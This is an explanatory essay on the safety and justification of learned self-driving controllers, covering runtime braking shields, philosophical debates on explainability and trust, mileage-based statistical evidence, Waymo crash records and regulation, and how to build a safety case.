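The policy proposes an action ten times a second. The shield calculates the speed and gap that the action would produce 0.1 seconds later. If the gap would be shorter than the stopping distance at that speed, the shield rejects the action and applies full braking instead.

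Suppose the obstacle is 22 metres away. If the policy proposes holding its speed, the gap would shrink to 20.5 metres, which is enough to stop in, so the shield allows it. If the policy proposes accelerating at 3 m/s², the car would reach 15.3 m/s with 20.49 metres left and need 21.04 metres to stop, so the shield brakes. If the policy holds its speed and then proposes to do so again, the gap would fall to 19 metres, which is too short. The shield rejects the second proposal while the gap is still 20.5 metres, and the car stops 25 centimetres from the obstacle.

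The proof is a short induction that assumes the car starts with at least *D*(*v*) in front of it. At each step, either the proposed action leaves at least the new stopping distance, or the shield brakes while there is still enough room to stop, so the car never reaches the obstacle. The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds for a network of any size, even one that outputs random commands, and still holds after the developer retrains it. But a readable tree or a verified network needs checking again after each change.

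The proof depends on the numbers it assumes. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², a car that starts braking 20.25 metres away hits the obstacle at 8.7 m/s, or 31 km/h. Designers can assume weaker braking, but at 3 m/s² the required gap grows to 39 metres and the shield will intervene much more often.

The proof also does not show that the policy is sensible. A car that never moves satisfies the shield, and so does one that runs every red light on an empty road. Farooq and Iqbal likewise note that shielding enforces safety limits at run time without verifying the learned behaviour.

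Engineers can extend the idea to dangers other than a short gap. A runtime monitor may check whether a camera is blocked, whether two sensors disagree or whether the network has taken too long to answer. If something is wrong, it hands control to a simpler fallback that engineers trust because they can test it thoroughly or prove it correct. The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still cope, just as the shield has to brake before the gap is too short. A building can easily fall back on its old heating schedule, and has hours to switch. A car's fallback can usually stop the car, although stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous. An aircraft's fallback must be able to keep it flying.

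### Where the guarantees end

All these methods assume that the controller perceives its surroundings correctly. In the stopping example, the shield is useless if the car doesn't detect the obstacle. If the car detects it only at 18 metres, it will still hit the obstacle at 5.2 m/s under full braking. A designer can compensate for a short detection range by limiting speed. For example, a car that can reliably see only 12 metres ahead in fog must travel at no more than 11.4 m/s. But the evidence that the sensors are reliable at that range comes from road tests and statistics, and the conclusion that the car can stop in time is only as certain as that evidence. A readable tree has the same weakness. It can accurately show that the car kept going because the sensors detected no one in its path, even if someone was there.

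Designers also have to make assumptions about how other road users will move. If the vehicle ahead is also travelling at 15 m/s and never brakes harder than 8 m/s², it will need at least 14.1 metres to stop, so a gap of 6.2 metres behind it is enough. A shield that treated every vehicle as stationary would require a gap of 20.25 metres and brake hard whenever someone merged into a smaller one. A shield that relied on the 8 m/s² limit would fail if the vehicle ahead hit a wall. Assuming the worst about everyone would keep a car out of every busy junction, because any driver might suddenly swerve.

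Some standards are hard to write as rules. The air traffic controllers who watched the agent Hawk complained that it was "over controlling", although it kept the aircraft apart. Drivers are expected to be considerate and to notice when a pedestrian is about to step out. A designer can substitute something measurable, such as keeping 1.5 metres from cyclists, but on a narrow road this may force the car over the centre line. If another rule forbids crossing the line, the shield needs an order of priority that can't be derived mathematically.

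Overrides can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Suppose the shield in the example brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, and a motorcyclist is riding 10 metres behind at the same speed. He takes a second to react and then brakes as hard as the car. He needed a gap of 15 metres, so he hits the car at a relative speed of 6 m/s. If the car had braked at 3 m/s², he would have come no closer than 7 metres. But a shield that always brakes this gently has to start braking 39 metres from every possible obstacle, and will react to more that turn out to be harmless. Adding the rider to the shield's rule would require an assumption about how fast he reacts and a decision about how much risk to a possible cyclist ahead is acceptable to protect the motorcyclist behind.

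## Can a decision be justified if nobody can explain it?

A company can have good reasons to put an opaque controller on the road, because tests and records can show how it behaves even if nobody understands how it works. It is much less clear whether those reasons also justify a particular action to the person it harms. Philosophers who care mainly about results tend to think they do, while others think the company owes more to the people at risk.

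### The action, the policy and the deployment

Someone who asks for a justification may be asking about a single action, the policy that produced it, or the choice to deploy the system. Suppose two companies run robotaxis in the same city. The first has tested its cars for years, and they injure far fewer people per kilometre than the drivers they replace. One night, one of its cars brakes hard for a plastic bag that its sensors can't distinguish from a crouching child, and a motorcyclist runs into the back of it. The second company never tested its cars in the dark, but that same night one of them encounters a real child and stops in time.

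The company was right to deploy the first car, even though the car's action turned out badly. The second car's company was wrong to deploy it, and was lucky that the car did what anyone would want.

The first company can also defend its policy of braking hard for anything that might be a person. Suppose that in 10,000 such encounters, 100 of the objects are people, a car that kept going would hit 60 of them, and hard braking causes five rear-end collisions. On those figures, braking is the right policy, and given what the car could detect, it was also the right action on the night when the object was a plastic bag. But a policy can have faults even if the deployment is justified. Zoox took this position when it conceded that its cars had braked unnecessarily hard but denied that this was an unreasonable risk.

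Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, add that a process can be objectionable even if its results look fair. In their example, doctors in a flu outbreak treat the sickest patients first. After finding that they have treated mostly white people, they switch to treating the poorest patients, most of whom are black. The final totals may be balanced, but the doctors changed their rule partway through and ought to explain why. A car company that changes its braking policy overnight through a software update is in a similar position.

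According to Buijsman (2026) in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, John Rawls held that an imperfect procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough, and that consistently applying a just procedure justifies the individual decisions. A fair trial can therefore justify a verdict that later proves wrong. By the same reasoning, the first car's braking was justified because a good and properly tested policy produced it. Much of the dispute about opaque systems is over whether the injured motorcyclist has to accept this justification.

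### Is reliability enough?

The best-known argument that reliability is enough comes from medicine. The philosopher Alex John London made it in 2019, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors are right to use some treatments although nobody knows how they work.
2. They are right because trials show that the treatments help, and trials are often more dependable than theories about how treatments work.
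3. Trials can show the same about an opaque AI system.
4. So where people know little about causes, doctors should prefer the more accurate system even if nobody can explain it.

Paracetamol illustrates the first step. As Babic and colleagues note, people have trusted it for decades, although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. The history of breast cancer surgery supports the second step. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible, on the plausible theory that this would prevent the cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was wrong.

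The third step is weaker for a learned controller than for a drug. Paracetamol remains the same molecule, but a developer may retrain a controller every few months, and the old trial then describes a different policy from the one in use. A trial also provides evidence only about what it tests. In one case, a neural network trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records, but only because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home could have killed some of these patients. Researchers noticed the danger without a trial, by reading a simpler model of the same data.

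London limited his conclusion to fields where people know little about causes, and driving is only partly such a field. Engineers understand the physics of braking, so they can be expected to show that a car will stop in time. Nobody has a comparable theory of how to recognise a child in a camera image. London's argument therefore supports an opaque vision system more strongly than an opaque brake controller.

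Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) reached a similar conclusion through the theory of knowledge. Their position, which Buijsman quotes and criticises, is a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs:

1. A person can be justified in believing the result of a reliable process without knowing how the process works.
2. Formal methods, performance measures, expert judgement and good research practice can establish that an algorithm is reliable.
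3. Some opaque medical systems meet this standard.
4. So a doctor can be justified in believing that a chemotherapy dose is right because a reliable system recommended it.

The second step requires more than a good test score. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates criminality from photographs of faces. Even if it did well in a test, it would fail this standard because experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality. Checking this requires knowing at least what information the system uses, so the argument still depends on some transparency.

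Reliabilism also has an old difficulty called the generality problem. Any one belief comes from many processes at once, some more reliable than others. Suppose a car's braking decisions are right 99.9 per cent of the time overall, but only 70 per cent when a light has just turned green and a cyclist is nearby. At such a light, a passenger has much weaker grounds for believing the car is braking for a good reason than the overall figure suggests. But nobody will know to use the lower figure unless someone has discovered that the car is less reliable in such situations. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, an error few testers would have thought to check for.

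A doctor can be justified in believing that the dose is right and still not be allowed to give it, for example because the patient has refused treatment. Buijsman therefore separates what people may believe from whether they may use an opaque system when mistakes have serious consequences.

Buijsman's main reply to London is that accurate advice doesn't guarantee good outcomes if a person has to act on it. He cites an experiment in which 181 recruiters assessed job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate put in less effort and did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate. This is a serious problem for systems that advise doctors, but it hardly affects a controller that brakes within a tenth of a second, because no person has to act on its output. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system does lead to better results, those results give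 no reason to reject it.

Buijsman also argues that explanations help people correct mistakes, and this does apply to cars. Engineers who know why a car braked for a plastic bag may be able to fix the fault precisely, so an explainable system might improve faster. He admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, since developers can often do little except retrain a network on different data.

### Do people explain themselves any better?

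Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, discuss an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) that critics of opaque machines apply a double standard:

1. People often don't know why they decided as they did, and when they do know they may not be honest about it.
2. Society lets people make high-stakes decisions anyway.
3. It is inconsistent to demand more of machines unless they differ from people in some relevant way.
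4. So unless someone can point to such a difference, opacity is no reason to keep machines from making these decisions.

A person's explanation of a decision may not describe what caused it. In research on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, some gave fluent explanations for actions that the speaking half of the brain had not started. A driver who brakes in an emergency also acts before putting any reason into words, and her later account may be partly guesswork.

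Grant and colleagues accept much of this, but reply that if people and opaque systems are both hard to inspect, decision-makers can use an interpretable model instead, which often performs about as well. This is a good reply for bail or lending decisions, but nobody has yet built an interpretable model that can drive from camera images. For cars, the argument therefore depends on whether people and machines differ in a relevant way. *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021) argues that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in two kinds of situation, and gives automated transport as an area where this matters.

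An investigator can ask a human driver whether she checked her mirror, or what she would have done if the cyclist had been farther away, and compare her answers with what witnesses saw. Some controllers can produce text in reply to such questions, but the experiments on driving models show that the text may have little to do with the path the model plans. However, if the company has kept the logs and the right version of the software, an investigator can rerun the controller on the recorded scene repeatedly, removing the cyclist or moving the motorcycle. This may reveal more about the cause than an honest driver could.

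Another difference is that people can be punished. A driver may lose her licence and a doctor may lose the right to practise, and both know this when they act. Punishing a controller makes no sense, but courts and regulators can penalise the people who built and approved it. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that these people must also supply the justification. A technical method may show that a feature had a large effect on a decision, but not that it should have. To justify that effect, someone has to refer to choices that people made in training. In one of their examples, developers let a car mistake more objects for pedestrians so that it will miss fewer real ones. This makes needless braking more likely, but the developers can explain and defend the choice even if nobody can explain the network.

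Copying one driving policy across many cars changes the risk. Suppose one driver in 100 habitually brakes dangerously beside cyclists. A city with 1,000 drivers will have about ten such drivers. If 1,000 cars instead run the same policy, and that policy has a 1 per cent chance of containing the same fault, the expected number of dangerous cars is still ten, but the actual number will be either none or 1,000. Grant and colleagues note that some writers treat scale as a reason for a stricter standard, and that Zerilli and colleagues object. Copying also makes faults easier to correct, because a single software update can fix the whole fleet, whereas the ten drivers would each have to change their habits. Scale is therefore a strong reason to test more before release and to correct faults quickly, but a weaker reason to demand explanations.

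### What decision-makers owe the people they affect

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without telling him the charge. He can't defend himself, and he couldn't have avoided arrest because he never learns the rules. Vredenburgh's real-life example is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to rate its teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs partly because of its scores and could find nobody to tell them why.

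She argues that people have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. This means having a say in the rules, being able to plan around them, and getting mistakes corrected. The interest supports a right to explanation if it is important and widespread, if explanations protect it better than the alternatives, and if providing them isn't too burdensome. She limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid.

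Vredenburgh thinks these institutions mainly owe people a general account of their rules and the reasons for them. For example, the Australian government used an algorithm that assumed people earned their income evenly over the year, so it wrongly told many people with seasonal work that they had been overpaid in benefits. Once the general method became public, people could correct these mistakes without knowing exactly how the algorithm had handled their own case. Vredenburgh would also give people free access to experts who help them understand and challenge decisions, much as caseworkers do in a welfare office.

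She wrote about institutions such as courts, employers and welfare offices, but her argument arguably also covers a motorcyclist in a city that allows robotaxis, because he can't easily avoid them. Nobody could give him reasons in the tenth of a second before a car brakes. But the company could announce in advance that its cars may brake hard if a light has just changed and a cyclist is near the crosswalk, so that he could leave more room. After a crash, he would need an expert to read the logs and tell him whether the car had behaved as announced.

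Vredenburgh allows the announced rule to be simpler than the real policy. But she would forbid a high-stakes procedure that distributes harms if it is so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to act around it. By that test, a car company must be able to predict its cars' behaviour well enough to describe it, even if it can't explain the network. This test is demanding because a rule that correctly describes the cars in ordinary traffic may mislead people in the unusual situations where cars are most likely to surprise them. *No right to an explanation*, by contrast, argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one.

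Grant and colleagues think that decision-makers often have no duty to disclose how they decide, and that disclosure isn't enough. A judge who decides on bail by flipping a coin wrongs the defendant even if she tells him so. They argue that she owes him due consideration, which means using a procedure that responds properly to his moral claims.

Due consideration includes weighing the right evidence. In one example, a risk-scoring tool rates a defendant as dangerous because of his criminal record. His neurologist has testified that a brain tumour caused his crimes and that surgeons have since removed it, but the tool cannot take this into account. A judge who relied on the score alone would treat him unfairly, even if the tool is accurate on average. Systems can also use evidence they shouldn't. One tool for screening job applications learned to favour people named Jared. Decision-makers will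 find it hard to discover either kind of fault in an opaque system.

A car company can't consider the claims of a motorcyclist behind the car while the car is braking, so it has to consider them in advance. Suppose a car has a rear-facing camera, but its developers left following traffic out of the training reward. They have then ignored available evidence about someone the car can hurt. They could discover the problem without understanding the network, by adding a motorcycle behind a simulated car and checking whether the braking changes.

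Grant and colleagues also argue that some decisions need a person to make them. They imagine computer models that perfectly reproduce the verdict each juror would have reached, using the same rules of reasoning. A court that replaced its jurors with these models would reach the same verdicts, and it need not be less transparent, since juries don't have to give reasons. But Grant and colleagues think the defendant would still lose something important, because no fellow citizen would have thought about his case and taken responsibility for the verdict. If they are right, it can be wrong to automate a decision even if the system is perfectly explainable.

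It is unclear whether emergency braking is a decision of this kind. Grant and colleagues say that people should normally decide to take a life only after considering the matter "as carefully as circumstances allow". In a tenth of a second, a human driver has almost no time to think, so little is lost when software replaces her. But the car's designers have months to decide how much danger to a motorcyclist behind is acceptable to protect what might be a child ahead. The duty to consider the matter carefully would then fall on them, and they would fail in it if they accepted whatever trade-off training produced. Even if they met it, nobody would consider the motorcyclist's particular case, but a human driver in an emergency would hardly have done so either.

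### Justifying and contesting without an explanation

Babic and colleagues argue that people affected by an automated decision need a justification more than an explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An American appeal court reviewing a trial judge's decision checks whether her stated reasons are sound and whether she made legal errors. It does not usually try to find out what motivated her. Similarly, whether a patient's low place in a queue for kidneys is acceptable depends on factors such as medical need, likely benefit and fairness. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable system even if nobody can explain it.

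But the cause of a decision can affect whether it is acceptable. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that an appeal court would care if the judge had taken a bribe. They also imagine a transparent algorithm for allocating organs that uses legitimate factors, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. They use this example to show that understanding a system can destroy trust in it, but it also counts against relying on normative reasons alone. If the algorithm were opaque, a hospital could honestly defend almost every decision on medical grounds and never notice the rule about cars.

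Testers could find the rule by changing the car in a patient's record and rerunning the algorithm, if they thought to try it. A good justification therefore needs some evidence about what affects the decisions, but that evidence can be much less than an explanation of how the system works.

Muralidharan and Savulescu define justifiability as an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone can automate justification, because the facts in training data can't determine which moral principle should take priority. A car can record that it detected a cyclist, but they think a person has to argue that braking hard was acceptable.

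The people affected may want to dispute that argument. Schmude et al. (2025) distinguish explainability, which helps people understand a system, from contestability, which lets them challenge its decisions and appeal. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer (2021) proposed a way to contest decisions without first explaining them. As Buijsman describes it, the affected person proposes a different boundary between decisions, and a test checks whether it is better overall than the system's own.

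The motorcyclist might propose that a car with a rider close behind should brake at no more than 3 m/s² unless a person is almost certainly ahead. Engineers could replay a year of recorded braking events in simulation under his rule and under the existing policy, and count the injuries in each case. If his rule led to fewer injuries, the company would have to change its policy or explain why the number of injuries was the wrong measure.

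Buijsman objects that nobody knows where an opaque system's boundaries are, so it may be unclear what the alternative would change or why it would be better. This is less of a problem for cars, because engineers can compare two policies by simulating what the cars do. But the comparison might not reveal what went wrong in the original case, so the company could fix that case and leave the same fault in others. A motorcyclist also has neither the logs nor a simulator, so the procedure does little to help him unless the company or a regulator has to run the test on his behalf.

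It also can't help him while the car is braking. Alfrink et al. describe contestable systems as open to human intervention during design and development as well as after a decision. For a fast controller, design and development matter most. Motorcyclists' groups would need a chance to challenge the braking policy before the company releases it, when changing it could still prevent injuries.

### Trusting machines or the people behind them

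Some philosophers think that people can rely on machines but can't trust them. Annette Baier drew the distinction in a 1986 essay. If someone we trust fails us, we may feel betrayed, but if we were merely relying on them, we are only disappointed. In her example, Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time, but he would not have betrayed them by oversleeping. On this view, a passenger relies on a robotaxi as she relies on a lift.

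If trust is a willingness to depend on a system while exposed to harm, people can trust machines, and researchers can measure how much they do. The dispute is therefore partly about what "trust" means. But Baier's distinction helps show who has wronged whom. If a company knew that its cars braked dangerously beside cyclists and kept quiet, the company would have betrayed its passengers' trust, while the cars would only have malfunctioned.

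Babic and colleagues argue that trust in a product usually depends more on the institutions around it than on technical understanding. People take an approved drug because they believe it has been through large clinical trials and that the regulator cares about their safety. They would stop trusting the approval if they thought the regulator didn't care. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that institutions can abuse this trust, and that some have more credibility than they deserve.

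Trust in a regulator is justified only if the regulator has independent evidence of how a controller behaves and the power to take it off the road. The regulator doesn't have to understand the controller's network. But if it only repeats the company's own figures, a motorcyclist who trusts it is relying on the company's word.

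## How much evidence justifies putting a learned controller into service?

A company can show within a few million miles that its self-driving cars injure people less often than human drivers do. Showing the same for deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles, and both results apply only to the roads and software the cars used. To justify releasing a new version or entering a new city, the company also needs reasons to expect the cars to be safe under the new conditions, which it usually sets out in a safety case.

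### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a car has the same small probability *r* of killing someone in every mile it drives. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e⁻ʳⁿ. A long record without a death is good evidence that the true rate is below *r* if a car with rate *r* would very probably have killed someone by then. For 95 per cent confidence, such a car must have had no more than a 5 per cent chance of getting that far. Solving e⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, or about 3, so

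*n* ≈ 3/*r*.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, used this reasoning to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that, given a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

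One death lengthens the test to about 435 million miles, and two deaths to about 578 million. Even a car twice as safe as human drivers will probably fail the original test, because it has a 78 per cent chance of killing someone within 275 million miles.

Less severe crashes happen more often, so data on them builds up faster. This table gives human drivers' injury-crash rates in the American cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates.

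| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

A low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because a car might avoid most of the minor collisions that sprain necks and still fail to detect a pedestrian on a fast, dark road.

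The rule also assumes that *r* never changes. A company that drives 100 million miles a year and updates its software every two months collects only about 17 million miles on each version. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that all the past miles count only if nothing has changed. It suggests asking how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had, since nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe.

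Suppose that, after design reviews and simulation, engineers are 90 per cent sure that a new version will cause one death per billion miles. They see a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would raise this to 30. If the cars then drive 100 million miles without a death, the probability of the fault falls to about 0.6 per cent. That is a strong conclusion from far fewer than 275 million miles, but it depends on the initial 90 per cent estimate, which someone has to justify. It also assumes that the cars drove in conditions where the fault could cause a death. If the fault affects only driving in snow, 100 million miles in Phoenix provide no evidence about it.

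### The longest public record

Waymo publishes how far its cars have driven without a human driver. Other companies don't, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, so outsiders can't calculate how often those companies' cars crash.

Waymo's main study is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. It counts Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that operators of automated cars must file with the federal regulator. The human benchmark is based on police-reported crashes and total mileage in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's summary reports 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes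 at intersections. The British Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on safety standards, adds that there were 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries.

To make the benchmark fair, the researchers gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. They also raised the injury-crash rate for human drivers, because by a federal estimate 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles driven in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026.

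| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human rate for injuries would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did the independent study for IIHS. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one, rather than adjusting the human figures. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.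 Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 60 and 75 per cent. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, though Waymo's cars had driven few miles there.

Part of Waymo's advantage on injuries comes from empty cars. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect across all operators, using crashes above a threshold of severity. Someone was hurt in 66 per cent of the crashes of human-driven vehicles and 28 per cent of those of driverless cars. Leaving out the empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44 per cent, which closes about 42 per cent of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but Teoh and colleagues note that it could disappear if robotaxis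 add enough traffic. Waymo's statement that at least 841 people avoided injury does not account for this possibility, because Waymo assumes that human drivers would have covered the same miles.

The companies also write the crash reports. Jang had a language model classify crashes from the written accounts and compared its answers with the recorded points of contact. The points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of those that way. Teoh and colleagues judged severity largely from similar accounts, so bland descriptions could have made Waymo's rate look lower. Insurance claims offer a partial check. The Department for Transport cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries, although Waymo supplied data for that study too.

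The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, which endanger the motorcyclist behind a braking car. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end crashes with an injury, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers. Those 88 were almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40 per cent less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Sudden braking may partly explain the smaller reduction, but any driver has less control over the vehicle behind than over the gap in front.

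Even this record can't settle the question of deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, none of them apparently Waymo's fault. Two of these, in San Francisco and Arizona, fall within the period up to June 2026. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. If there were no other deaths, two in 271.3 million miles show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below 2.3 per 100 million, about twice the national figure. (This comparison is rough, because the national rate includes freeways and several vehicles can be involved in one death.)

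### Known dangers and a falling crash rate

In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard". The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that the company's crash rate per mile was falling. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, three of its cars had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo had already changed its software after similar incidents in the spring.

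Waymo said the incursions on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries, so they add nothing to its injury rate. But luck may explain why nobody was hurt. A dozen incursions without an injury would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than about 22 per cent of such incursions injure someone.

Waymo's recalls involved other dangers of this kind. It recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after some passed school buses with their lights flashing. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) describes two more recalls, in May over flooded roads and in June over freeway construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports another two in November. It adds that federal investigators are looking into further school-bus violations, most of which happened after Waymo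 said it had installed the fix.

Waymo's record still justifies keeping its cars on city streets like those where they earned it, even without an explanation of any single decision. If a regulator withdrew the cars because nobody understood the network, and people drove themselves instead, more people would probably be hurt. The record is much weaker support for driving on freeways, or in snow, which these cities seldom get. It also doesn't justify leaving in place a danger that the company knows about and could remove. California could therefore have accepted all of Waymo's figures and still made the same decision.

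Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than people do is not enough to make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A stricter comparison would use only sober and attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo says it uses its safety case to decide whether a version is safe enough before releasing it, and doesn't claim that its record shows this.

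### A numerical target or a standard of behaviour?

British ministers will have to decide whether a car may drive itself while they still have little record of its driving in Britain. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make such cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall. Some people asked the Department for Transport to express this standard as a number, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The draft principles it published for consultation in June 2026 contain no such number.

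The department expects the first British fleets to be too small to produce statistically significant results. It also sees no easy benchmark, because risk varies between types of road and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. Collision figures are available only after cars are on the road, which is too late to inform the decision to authorise them.

These reasons are strongest for deaths. Twenty cars that each drive 40,000 miles a year would need about 344 years to cover 275 million miles. But they would cover 0.8 million miles in one year. If they had no injury crashes in that year, their injury crash rate would be shown to be below that of human drivers in Waymo's cities. A fleet as good as Waymo's would have a 59 per cent chance of doing this. A numerical target for injuries could therefore become practical quite soon after cars enter service, provided that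 Britain had a reliable benchmark.

The department instead based its draft on how a careful and competent driver behaves. Such a driver controls the vehicle well, anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules, deals safely with other road users and adapts to conditions. The ten draft principles also require cars to be predictable to others and to stay within the limits their makers designed them for. Examiners can test behaviour in simulation, on a track and on the road before anyone rides in the car. Two British agencies have already adapted driving examiners' framework for such tests. The department considers the standard higher than average driving, since average drivers include people who are able but careless.

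A standard of behaviour can reveal faults that don't appear in collision figures. A car that passes a stopped school bus or drives into roadworks fails the standard even if nobody is hurt. Respondents to an earlier call for evidence also said that good drivers drive smoothly, without harsh braking, so the standard could cover the Zoox cars' needless stops.

The department assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will also have fewer collisions. People who pass a driving test have many abilities in common that the test doesn't check, such as recognising a child in a dinosaur costume as a child. A learned controller might pass every test and still lack these abilities. Participants in the department's workshops also found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous. Ministers will have to report each year on how the cars perform, so collision figures will eventually show whether the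 assumption is right. It is more practical to approve a small fleet based on its behaviour and then use its crash rate to decide whether it can grow.

### Building a safety case

A safety case connects the available evidence to a decision about one system in one setting. Its authors usually work through these steps:

1. State a top claim, such as that the system is acceptably safe, and say what "acceptably" means.
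2. Describe the context, including the software version, the operational design domain and the people at risk.
3. Divide the top claim into sub-claims, and explain why it follows if they are all true.
4. Give evidence for each sub-claim.
5. Record the doubts about every claim, piece of evidence and step in the argument, and say how the company has dealt with them.

An invented example is a driverless shuttle with a learned braking controller on a fixed route through a town. The top claim is that it will have fewer than 0.3 crashes per million miles that injure a pedestrian, slightly better than the human benchmark in Waymo's cities, and will not endanger people behind it by braking needlessly. The claim covers one version of the software, in daylight, on dry roads, at up to 10 m/s (36 km/h). A shield overrides the controller whenever the shuttle would otherwise be unable to stop in time.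 It uses a cautious braking rate of only 4 m/s², so it allows 13.5 metres for stopping from top speed.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle detects people at least 15 metres ahead | 10,000 test encounters without a miss | The tests may leave out unusual cases, such as someone lying in the road |
| It stops in time for anyone it detects | A proof for the shield, and brake tests | Worn tyres may lengthen the stopping distance |
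| It rarely brakes hard without need | 300,000 supervised miles without a needless hard stop | Traffic on the route may change |
| It stops operating when conditions exceed its limits | 600 trials with rain or a blocked camera, all caught by a monitor | Dirt may build up too slowly for the monitor to notice |
| These claims remain true in service | Weekly checks of the logs, and new tests for each software version | Staff may miss a gradual decline |

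The failure-free rule applies to test encounters as well as miles. Ten thousand encounters without a detection failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the shuttle fails to detect fewer than 3 people in 10,000. If someone is in its path once every 1,000 miles, it will fail to detect fewer than 0.3 people per million miles, which meets the first part of the target even if it hits all of them. Showing this by ordinary driving would take 10 million miles. The tests are quicker because they skip the roughly 999 miles between encounters, but they are useful only if the encounters resemble real ones, so 10,000 encounters with the same 20 volunteers would be much weaker evidence.

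Similarly, the 300,000 miles support a rate of less than one needless hard stop per 100,000 miles, and the 600 trials show that the monitor fails less than 0.5 per cent of the time. Simply multiplying such figures would be a mistake, because the failures may have a common cause. Heavy rain both blurs the camera and weakens the brakes, and if the monitor misses the rain, the first two sub-claims may both become false.

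Making the claim more modest can sometimes address a doubt. If the tests supported detection at only 12 metres, for example, the operator could lower the shuttle's top speed to match.

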